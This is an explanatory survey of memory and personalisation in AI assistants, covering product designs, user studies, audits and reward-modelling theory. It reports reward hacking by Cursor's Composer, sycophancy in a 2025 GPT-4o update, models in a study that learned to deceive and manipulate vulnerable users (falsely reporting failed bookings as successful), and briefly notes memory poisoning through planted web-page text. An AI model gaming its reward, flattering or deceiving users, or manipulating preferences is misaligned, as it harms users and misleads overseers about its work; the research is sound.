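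A daily summary can be a day out of date. A note written during a conversation avoids that delay, but it can't draw on later sessions as the summary can. With a note, Claude would have to decide in March how widely "short answers" applies before it had seen the student study in the evening.

Claude's memory was off by default when it launched in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By late 2026 it was on by default for all personal plans, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In workplace accounts, the organisation's owners decide whether memory is available. It is on by default for members of most organisations created since October 31, 2026, but members of older ones have to turn it on themselves.

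A settings page lists the topics, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic says that the list contains everything Claude remembers, whereas OpenAI describes its summary as partial. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. If the user allows it to, a notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive topic. Claude never saves some kinds of information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

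The topic files are easier to correct than a daily summary, but deleting a chat doesn't remove the topic entry that came from it. The user has to delete that entry separately, whereas under the old design Anthropic removed a deleted chat from the summary within a day.

Anthropic has changed other controls within months. In August 2026, it warned on its help page that turning memory off for an organisation would permanently delete every member's entries. By late November, it wrote on the same page that the entries would remain and that Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on.

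According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Gemini's memory learns from past chats and was on by default when Google brought it to the UK in April 2026. Users can also add notes by hand. Google's design is distinctive for Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use the contents of other Google products that the user connects, including Gmail, Photos, and search and YouTube history. In March 2026, Google offered the feature only to paying adults in the United States.

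With these connections, Gemini can infer preferences from what people have watched or searched for, even on subjects they have never discussed with an assistant. If the student watched a dozen two-minute videos about p-values, the system might infer that she likes short explanations, when she may have kept watching because none of them explained enough. Such inferences also take more work to correct. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could learn it again from either source.

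A user can turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat, but Google may still save that chat and use it to personalise other chats. Claude's switch for a single chat stops Claude from both using its memory in that chat and adding to it.

### Moving a profile to a rival

Claude and Gemini can both import what another assistant has stored. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, then pastes its reply into the new one. The prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* asks for every stored entry, with its date if there is one and in the user's own words where possible. It also tells the old assistant not to summarise or group anything. Google's prompt asks for a summary of preferences, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026).

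Anthropic's wording is better suited to keeping a condition such as "between meetings", but it can't recover one that the old assistant has already dropped. The condition can also be lost when the old assistant writes out the list, or when Claude extracts what it takes to be the key information and saves it as new entries. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in the imported memories.

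The list doesn't include the original conversations. If the new assistant has "prefers short answers" and the October session contradicts it, the assistant can't check the March request. With Gemini, a user can avoid this by uploading her full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude in files of up to 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. But Google saves the imported chats with her other activity, which it uses to improve its services, including by training AI models.

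On April 30, 2026, this page still listed imports as unavailable in the UK, although PPC Land reported that Google had begun rolling out its new UK features, including imports, on April 29. Help pages are the best public source on settings and defaults, but they can lag behind the product and don't show how well a feature works.

### Anthropic's background review for agents

Anthropic offers background consolidation to developers who build agents on its platform. It announced the feature, called dreaming, at a conference on May 6, 2026 (SiliconANGLE). The feature was still a research preview in late 2026.

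Anthropic's developer guide *Dreams* describes a way to clean up the notes that agents write as they work. Over many sessions, these notes fill up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. The developer starts a job in which a language model reads the existing notes and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The model then writes a new set of notes, merging duplicates and adding patterns it has found across sessions. The job takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and the developer pays for the text the model reads and writes.

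The job never changes the original notes. The developer can compare the old and new versions and discard the new one, or let the system adopt updates automatically. This design avoids some of the damage researchers found in agents that kept rewriting their own notes. The model can check an entry against the transcripts instead of relying only on an earlier rewrite, and a bad rewrite doesn't destroy the previous version. Both protections depend on the developer keeping the transcripts and the old notes.

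The rule for contradictions is more worrying for preferences. When entries conflict, the job replaces the old one with the latest value, which works for a company's new name or a moved deadline. But it could replace the statistics student's note about short answers when that note only needed a condition. Developers can give the job instructions, including what to leave unchanged, so a developer who foresaw this problem could ask it to keep work and study preferences separate. They can't use the instructions to fix a particular sentence and have to edit the new notes directly instead.

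Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that dreaming can find a team's shared preferences. This is useful for an agreed house style, but agents could also apply a majority preference to a colleague who doesn't share it.

The announcement's only result for dreaming comes from a customer, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests after they began remembering things such as workarounds for particular file types. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%. The result also concerns knowledge about tools, which is easier to check than a person's preferences.

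### Composer: new weights every few hours

Some companies also train a model's shared weights on how people use it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, first did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training it further on the suggestions that people accepted and rejected.

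Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

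Updating this quickly keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so, and on-policy data limited forgetting in the *Retaining by Doing* experiments. But Cursor makes far more updates than those experiments did. An update every five hours would add up to 144 in a month. If each lowered the same ability by a tenth of a point, too little to count as a significant regression, the total loss would be more than 14 points. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the loss, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

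Jackson and colleagues report results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. This is better evidence than a comparison of one year's product with the next, because both groups use the product under the same conditions. But they don't give the number of users or the margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of these small differences is chance.

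Cursor also disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which the model learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. In one, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls, which are malformed requests to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so those calls never received a penalty. Proper attempts at hard tasks usually failed, so training made them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, broken calls could then become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

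In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because people often want such questions. But nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked them, and the share of replies that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

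Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulated environment, because people who want to get something done won't put up with a model that cheats. Their condition is that the reward "truly captures what users want". It comes reasonably close in programming, where code that doesn't work soon causes trouble, but a user asking about a p-value or a quarrel with a landlord may like a wrong answer and never learn that it was wrong.

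Updates like these also change the model for everyone. If most people respond better to long explanations, training makes long explanations more likely for the student at work too, and she has no stored entry to edit. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Training would then average over fewer people, but it still wouldn't learn her preferences separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

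On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked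 beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

*total = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval*

where *w* is the weight on immediate approval. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With *w* at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.64. If two changes each add 0.2, *w* reaches 0.6 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66, although neither change alone would have reversed the order. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and changes to memory and data would act less directly than this.

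OpenAI said it had seen cases where a user's stored memories made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. The later experiments with stored profiles and notes found large increases in several models, though mostly on questions that researchers had chosen to elicit sycophancy. Both findings could be true if memory increases sycophancy mainly on a limited range of questions.

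OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the model because the test results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when an A/B test is favourable.

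The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly on the same thing. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test. Cursor's test has the same weakness to the extent that its measures overlap with its rewards.

OpenAI's post-mortem is good evidence that an update trained partly on user ratings became sycophantic and passed the usual checks, because a company gains little by inventing its own failure. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described no runs in which it removed only those ratings. A single case also can't show how often such updates go wrong, since companies may not notice or report other failures.

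### Training on approval in a controlled experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the effect of such feedback in a controlled setting a few months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained language models by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users. The scenarios included therapy-like conversations and an assistant that made bookings.

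The models reliably learned to get approval by manipulating and deceiving users. The booking assistant, for instance, learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Manipulation of a vulnerable 2% of users would be hard to find in a deployed product. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from that 2%. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users gave the model higher ratings. After training, the models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

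Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training and by having another language model filter out bad examples. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, and some models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment provides evidence that OpenAI's account lacks, because the researchers controlled the feedback and could compare each model with its earlier version. But they used small models from 2024 and decided in advance which users would be vulnerable, so the 2% is not an estimate for ChatGPT's users, and the results don't show that GPT-4o singled anyone out. The models also had to detect signs of vulnerability from the conversation, whereas an assistant with a long-term profile of the user could have that information before the conversation began.

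## Studies of people using and correcting an assistant's memory

Only a real user can tell researchers whether an assistant's note that she "prefers short answers" is correct, whether she wants the assistant to use it for her current question, and whether she still wants it a month later. Her answer may be yes to one of these questions and no to the others.

The MultiSessionCollab study's human participants couldn't settle this because researchers had assigned them most of their preferences. Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people about assistants' memories of them.

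### Answers with and without a person's memories

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a group from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities had people paste a prompt into their own ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT used past conversations and existing memories to write a profile of each person, covering subjects such as daily routine, food, work and shopping. Participants could edit their profiles, and added specific events from the past month.

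The researchers then took questions from each participant's own history. For each question, software retrieved nine entries by similarity, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered twice, once with the entries and once without. The participant saw both answers, unlabelled, and chose the one she would rather receive. After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people:

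| Condition | Preferred with memory | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| "Where relevant", GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| "Where relevant", Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
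| "Where relevant", Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Instructing the models to personalise more made people like the answers less. The choice of model affected people's preferences even more than the instruction did. People preferred Gemini's answers without memory by almost two to one, but with GPT and Claude they more often preferred the personalised answers.

These percentages don't describe everyday use. A language model screened each participant's questions and kept the 15 where memory changed the answer most, so people rarely saw pairs where memory made little difference. ChatGPT and the participants were also told to leave out sensitive information, which probably removed some of the least welcome memories.

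One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The profile included an entry about being most productive around noon, and the personalised answer scheduled the main block from 12:00 to 2:00. The participant found the other answer much better but didn't explain why, and it suggested nearly the same hours. The entry may have been wrong, or correct but unnecessary, or the other answer may have had a better plan. Because participants judged whole answers rather than individual entries, the study measures whether they welcomed the use of memory but can't show whether the memories were correct.

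### Predicting which answer people will choose

The group also trained a small model to predict these choices. A language model first read examples of what people had chosen and proposed criteria that might explain them, such as whether an answer assumed too much about the person. The predicted probability that someone prefers the answer with memory is

*P = σ(b + w·x)*

where *x* is a list of 12 scores, most of which compare the two answers, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers tested the model on people it hadn't trained on, using only the 291 pairs in which the participant had found one answer much better.

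The predictor got 72.8% of the choices right, compared with 55.0% for the weak baseline of always picking the answer without memory. Based on the published breakdown, a rule that picked the answer with memory for GPT and Claude and the one without memory for Gemini would have scored about 64%. The two largest weights were for headings and length, so the predictor partly learned that people like longer answers with more structure. Using only the three criteria about memory, it got 62.5% right.

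GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers asked it to predict people's choices directly, getting 58.1% correct. It picked the personalised answer in 67.2% of pairs, while people picked it in 45.0%. A benchmark that uses a language model to judge personalisation may therefore reward more of it than users want.

People weren't entirely consistent either. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them, or 73.9% where their first preference had been strong. The paper describes its predictor as approaching this level of consistency, but 73.9% isn't a ceiling. If each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability *q*, two choices agree with probability

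*q² + (1 − q)²*

This equals 0.739 when *q* is about 0.85, so a perfect predictor of settled preferences could get about 85% of single choices right. The estimate is rough because it rests on 46 comparisons. Even so, an assistant shouldn't infer much from one choice between a short answer and a long one, because the same person might choose differently on another day.

The researchers tested only single answers, not long conversations or agents, and they haven't yet used the predictor to train an assistant. They warn that a predicted preference for personalised answers is not consent to keep someone's information.

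### Two weeks with a companion that remembers

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave people more time to discover an assistant's mistakes. For 14 days, 19 adults aged 18 to 33 used PAIR, an emotional-support companion. They described events from their day, rated their feelings and had short conversations with it, completing 1,093 sessions in all.

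PAIR kept a summary of an opening interview about the user's life, habits and concerns, along with one example event and the user's ratings of how it felt. After each evening session, a small language model added a summary of up to 150 words, covering recurring concerns, the user's corrections and how earlier advice had worked out.

Participants rated PAIR's understanding from 1 to 7 after each conversation, and those who gave a 4 or below were asked for a correction. They gave one in only 44 sessions (4%), and in seven of these the person said she couldn't judge. Of the other 37 corrections, 15 were about the direction, strength or tone of an emotion, eight about the situation, eight about memory and six about the kind of support the person wanted. PAIR often got the emotion right but exaggerated it. One participant said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

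Participants made only eight complaints about PAIR's memory in 1,093 sessions, but they described more problems in interviews afterwards. Twelve of the 19 participants said that PAIR had forgotten something, and six said it had confused when events happened or how they were related. Nine said their corrections hadn't lasted or that they had stopped making them. The form didn't ask what was wrong when people rated a conversation 5 or higher, so it could miss forgotten details in those conversations. A company that used the number of corrections to measure its memory's accuracy could also overestimate it, because people may stop correcting errors.

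Some corrections did last. One woman noticed calmer language after she objected to the exaggeration, and another saw an improvement after correcting PAIR two or three times. A third participant said PAIR accepted a clarification but later forgot it. Quan and colleagues don't trace where such corrections were lost. They may have been left out of the evening summary, which had to fit corrections and everything else that had happened that day into 150 words.

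The participants also changed, writing opening descriptions that were about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter over two weeks. One participant had learned to be concise, another left out details so that PAIR would ask about them, and a third shared less after getting repetitive advice. An assistant that assumed users who write shorter messages like brevity would probably be wrong about the last two.

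### What the person told it and what the system concluded

One participant complained that PAIR "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session". The participant had accurately described some occasional activities, but the system treated them as regular habits.

Quan and colleagues recommend that a memory page separate what users said from how the system interpreted it, and temporary states from recurring preferences. Each entry would include its source conversation and date. For the statistics student, "short answers, please, I'm between meetings" would appear as her statement and "prefers short answers" as an interpretation, so she could reject the interpretation without losing her statement. The interviews provide good reasons for this design, but the team hasn't tested it, and PAIR mixed corrections and interpretations in the same summaries.

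Even a correct and well-labelled memory entry can be unwelcome. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions objected when a companion returned to matters they considered settled or brought personal information into an unrelated task. In one role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. The user would need a way to restrict when the companion brings up that fear, because correcting the entry wouldn't help.

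### Editing one's own prompting habits

Promptile, a browser extension for ChatGPT, lets people limit when a preference applies by choosing whether to include it in each prompt (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Promptile*). It searches a person's old prompts for instructions worth reusing, such as a word limit or a request for simple language. When the person starts a new prompt, it shows relevant fragments beside the text box and inserts some of them. The person can delete, reword, move or add fragments before sending the prompt.

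Sixteen students each read two humanities papers, spending up to 15 minutes on each. They used Promptile for one and their own ChatGPT account, with memory on, for the other. Promptile drew on about a month of each student's prompts, 192 on average.

Fifteen of the 16 students changed at least one suggestion. On average, they reused 4.85 fragments per task, deleted 1.24, reworded 0.32 and added 0.19. They mostly kept or deleted fragments without changing the wording, and reworded about one for every 15 they reused. The fragments may have been accurate, since they came from the students' own prompts. Deleting may also be easier than rewriting, especially with a time limit.

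With Promptile, students typed 51 characters per task instead of 92 and reported less frustration. They took 146 seconds to prepare each prompt instead of 137, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They agreed most strongly that they could change or override the suggestions, rating this 6.13 out of 7 on average.

In a separate check with nine people, the system decided correctly 91% of the time whether a prompt contained a reusable preference. In some of its errors, it mistook a one-time request for a reusable preference. For example, one person asked for a summary of the core disputes in two legal cases, and the system inferred a preference for summarising cases separately, with matching points listed in parallel. The paper's introduction mentions an evaluation on WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, but the paper reports no results from it.

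### Whether people know what is stored

Promptile shows the user preferences as she writes. Commercial assistants usually keep their memory controls on a settings page, which helps only people who know about the memory and look for the controls.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought that memory lasted only as long as one chat window, which would give them no reason to check afterwards what the assistant had saved. Others thought that the company trained the model on their conversations, and one wasn't sure that a memory function existed.

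The participants wanted a great deal of control, including ways to edit and delete entries, choose which memories apply to a task, and see what the system had inferred about them. One wanted a warning whenever new information conflicted with an old entry, with the choice to accept or refuse the update. Such a warning would help the statistics student in October, because the assistant could ask whether long explanations should replace short ones or apply only in the evening.

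In practice, people often did something much simpler. One participant had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Another, whose assistant kept applying an old coding requirement, started over in a new environment instead of correcting it. Several withheld personal details in the first place.

Usage logs also show that people rarely manage an assistant's memory deliberately. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that direct commands from users accounted for only 4.64% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of entries were created without such a command. People may still care about control but expect an ordinary request to be enough.

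For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some hadn't realised that the AI would keep the information. Others couldn't find the right entry or control, or deleted something and still doubted that it was gone. A few took no action because they didn't know what would help or didn't believe that anything would.

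Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which replaces some of this work with a standing rule. The user picks from 15 categories, such as health or family, and any conversation that touches on them stays out of memory. Fifteen people compared it with a version that only let them delete memories afterwards, and they found FENCE clearer and more trustworthy. But FENCE had all the controls of the other version plus the rules, and the researchers told participants to assume they didn't want the information kept. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so if the student mentioned her exam anxiety while asking for longer explanations, the assistant would remember neither.

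### Who took part, and for how long

| Study | People | Time | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87 | About 30 minutes | People with a ChatGPT history, recruited online |
| Quan and colleagues | 19 | 14 days | Adults not receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 | One interview | People in China, mostly young and well educated |
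| Wan and colleagues | 16 | Two tasks of up to 15 minutes | Students, most of whom used language models daily |
| Xu and colleagues, survey | 146 | About 6 minutes | People who had wanted an AI to forget something |
| Xu and colleagues, comparison | 15 | About an hour | Weekly users who had wanted something kept out of memory |

The counts are very uncertain because so few people were interviewed. Twelve of 19 companion users reported forgotten context, but even in a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 40% to 80%. The interviews are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

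Recruitment also skewed each study's sample. Xu and colleagues turned away people who had never wanted an AI to forget anything, so their survey can't show how common that wish is. The preference study probably lost people who didn't want to run a profiling prompt on their chat history, and those people may like personalised answers least. Wan and colleagues left out working professionals because their prompts often contained confidential material. That excludes people like the statistics student, who also uses her assistant at work.

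Novelty effects are hardest to rule out in the short tests. The students were trying a new extension while thinking aloud for researchers, and they might delete fewer unsuitable fragments once the panel became routine. In the companion study, average helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, so enthusiasm showed no sign of wearing off. But five of the 24 people who enrolled had withdrawn, and payment depended partly on the number of days completed. The study also had no comparison group, and one participant couldn't tell whether PAIR had improved or she had become better at talking to it.

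None of these studies lasted long enough to show how people handle a preference they have outgrown. The longest ran for two weeks, while the student's request for short answers was seven months old when it began to cause trouble. To find out whether people still want what an assistant has stored, researchers would have to show them the same entries again months later, including the ones they had not corrected.

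## How a stored preference can be audited, revised and deleted

Researchers can find some errors in an assistant's memory by comparing each entry with the conversation it came from, without waiting months to question people again. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the main independent audit of this kind, covers 2,050 entries that ChatGPT saved about real users.

### An outside audit of ChatGPT's memory

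The researchers got their data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty ChatGPT users from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, requested their chat histories and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The logs showed a call to an internal tool whenever ChatGPT saved an entry, so the researchers could trace each entry to the message just before it. All the entries came from 65 of the 80 people.

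To find out who had prompted each entry, software searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". It found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%, and the researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT. But the search misses many ordinary requests. For example, "Short answers, please, I'm between meetings" contains none of those words, so a note based on it would be attributed to ChatGPT.

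GPT-4o then sorted the entries by content. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 52% as containing psychological information, mostly wishes and preferences. The second figure is more reliable, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for psychological information and 74% for personal data. The 28% is also probably too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. "Prefers short answers" is personal data if a company stores it under someone's account, even if the note contains no name.

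The researchers also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average percentage of an entry's words that software found in the user's history, not the share of entries that somebody found to be true. "Prefers short answers" scores 67% because it shares two of its three words with the statistics student's March request, and "Prefers short meetings" would score the same. The history also included earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake would score well. When the researchers compared entries only with the messages that triggered them, the average fell to 47%.

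In a separate check, GPT-4o rated whether each entry followed from the user's history. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 entries, although the evidence for some of them was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for an apparently fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the character's new job in sustainable fashion.

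The sample was small, nearly three quarters male, and mostly from the United States and Europe. ChatGPT wrote these entries under the design that OpenAI began to replace in June 2026, so the error rate could be quite different for the prose profiles it writes now.

To prevent unwanted entries, the researchers built a tool called Attribution Shield. It uses a language model to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message, then warns the user and suggests wording that reveals less. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewrites revealed less about the user, and human reviewers found that about nine in ten still got a useful answer. The researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT actually saved fewer memories from the rewrites. For the student,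 the tool might also remove "I'm between meetings", the detail a correct entry needs.

### Five questions about one entry

Whether the user's words support an entry is only one of the things an auditor needs to know. For "prefers short answers", there are five questions:

1. Is the entry grounded in what she said? Her March message supports "short answers", but the note turns one request into a general preference and drops "between meetings".
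2. Is it current? The date of the last edit doesn't show this, because a background process can rewrite a note without any new evidence. The auditor needs the last session in which she confirmed or contradicted it.
3. Where does it apply? All the evidence comes from work sessions, so the record gives no reason to use the note in the evening.
4. Does it change answers? The auditor asks the same questions with and without the note and counts the words.
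5. Do copies survive elsewhere? The same claim may also be in a summary, a search index, an adapter or a profile that she exported to another assistant.

Zhao and colleagues ran the fourth kind of test on RPMem by changing only one preference in an invented history. If the student's evening answers average 60 words with the note and 250 without it, the note is shortening them. If they average 60 words either way, correcting the note won't help, and the auditor should look for another cause, such as a second copy or a general instruction to be brief. The auditor should run each question several times, since a model's answers vary in length anyway.

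Suppose the auditor also finds that she asked for a short answer again at work on October 19. The corrected entry might look like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Prefers short answers | Wants short answers when she is between meetings |
| Source | Not recorded | Her own words: "Short answers, please, I'm between meetings" |
| Date | August 3, the last rewrite | Stated March 12, confirmed October 19 |
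| Scope | Everything | Questions at work, not evening study |
| Confidence | Not recorded | High: stated once, confirmed once |
| Review date | None | January 19, or sooner if she asks for more detail at work |

Her wish for long statistics explanations would get its own entry, with the October evening session as its source. The confidence field gives the evidence for the rating, because a "0.9" alone from a language model would be hard to check. On the review date, the assistant should look for new evidence or ask her, and keep the entry until it has an answer.

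The source field should also record whose words the entry is based on, because not everything in a conversation is about the user. Legal 500's *What Your AI Assistant Thinks It Knows About You* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a restaurant that suits a friend with a food allergy. The profile is wrong if the assistant stores the allergy as the customer's own. Even if the assistant correctly attributes the allergy to the friend, the company now holds health information about someone who may never have used its service.

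Text from files, emails and web pages can cause the same confusion. In one case from the ChatGPT audit, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved a name as the user's, presumably from the file. That is harmless if the file is the user's own CV, but the name would be wrong if she was helping a friend. Someone could also plant a sentence such as "this reader wants brief answers" in a web page to get it into an assistant's memory. If the memory entry recorded only the session, that sentence would look like something the user had said.

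### Which evidence should win

When a new session contradicts an old entry, the system needs a rule for deciding what to write. The simplest rule is to keep the latest statement, which is how Anthropic's background review for agents resolves conflicts. This works well for a new address. It fails if a student asks for two-line answers one evening because she is tired, since the system will still explain regression in two lines the next evening.

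*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's unstable moral judgements and separates legitimate changes from differences that a system might reasonably ignore. For example, a judgement that someone has thought over may deserve more weight than one made without considering all the information. The paper suggests reweighting the evidence to follow legitimate changes and using noise-tolerant training methods for random variation. But the first remedy makes a system respond more to a changed judgement and the second makes it respond less, and a single session rarely shows which one the system needs.

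Another rule gives repeated behaviour priority over a single statement. Unusual behaviour on one tired evening then does no harm, but a rare and important statement may count for too little. Suppose a user has ordered peanut noodles 30 times and then mentions a new peanut allergy. The system would keep recommending the noodles. Behaviour can also be a response to the assistant, so a user who has given up asking for longer answers may still want them.

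A system can keep both entries and record the context in which each applies. This works if the student wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, but not if her course has changed what she wants everywhere. In that case, the October entry applies only to evening study, the March entry still applies to her work questions, and she has to correct the same preference twice. A system that splits entries too readily could also end up with a separate rule for every unusual session.

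Asking the user seems to avoid all of these errors. But a question about her preferences is unwelcome when she has five minutes before a meeting, and she may tap "yes" just to get rid of it. Her answer will also depend on what she is doing at the time. A designer can treat the question as a cost and ask only if

*p × n × c > k*

where *p* is the probability that the entry is wrong, *n* is the number of sessions it will affect before the next review, *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *k* is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong answer costs her one extra message, and so does the question. With a 30% chance of error and ten sessions ahead, the expected cost of staying silent is three messages, so the assistant should ask. With a 5% chance, it is half a message, so the assistant should leave her alone. For an allergy, *c* is so large that even a small doubt justifies a question.

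Combining these rules would probably work better than using any one alone. The system could give a clear statement more weight than behaviour, keep any condition she attached to it, and ask her when two statements conflict in a way that would change the answer. Unless she wants the entry it overrides deleted, the system should mark it as superseded so that a wrong decision is easy to reverse.

### When the assistant can change what a person wants

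Asking the user doesn't help if the answer depends on when the system asks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food. Both requests are clear, but the assistant can't follow both.

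The assistant may also influence what the user wants. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The ordinary version has one reward function, *R(s, a, s′)*, which scores the move from situation *s* to situation *s′* after action *a*. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes

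*R_θ(s, a, s′)*

and the assistant's actions can change *θ* as well as the situation. The same action can then get different scores, depending on which version of the person does the scoring.

In their example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would score seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at +100. If the assistant shows them three times, and doing nothing counts as zero, the totals are:

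| Whose scores count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The assistant converts Bob if it serves his present or later preferences, but leaves him alone if it serves his earlier ones. Serving his later preferences is the most dangerous because it gives the assistant an incentive to convert him even if it acts only once. If the assistant uses the scores he gives at each moment, conversion becomes worthwhile from the third step.

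The earlier preferences give a good result only because Bob began as a sceptic. If he had begun as a believer, the assistant would keep him a believer and try to restore his belief whenever he started to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, since a locked-in Bob would say he wants to stay as he is.

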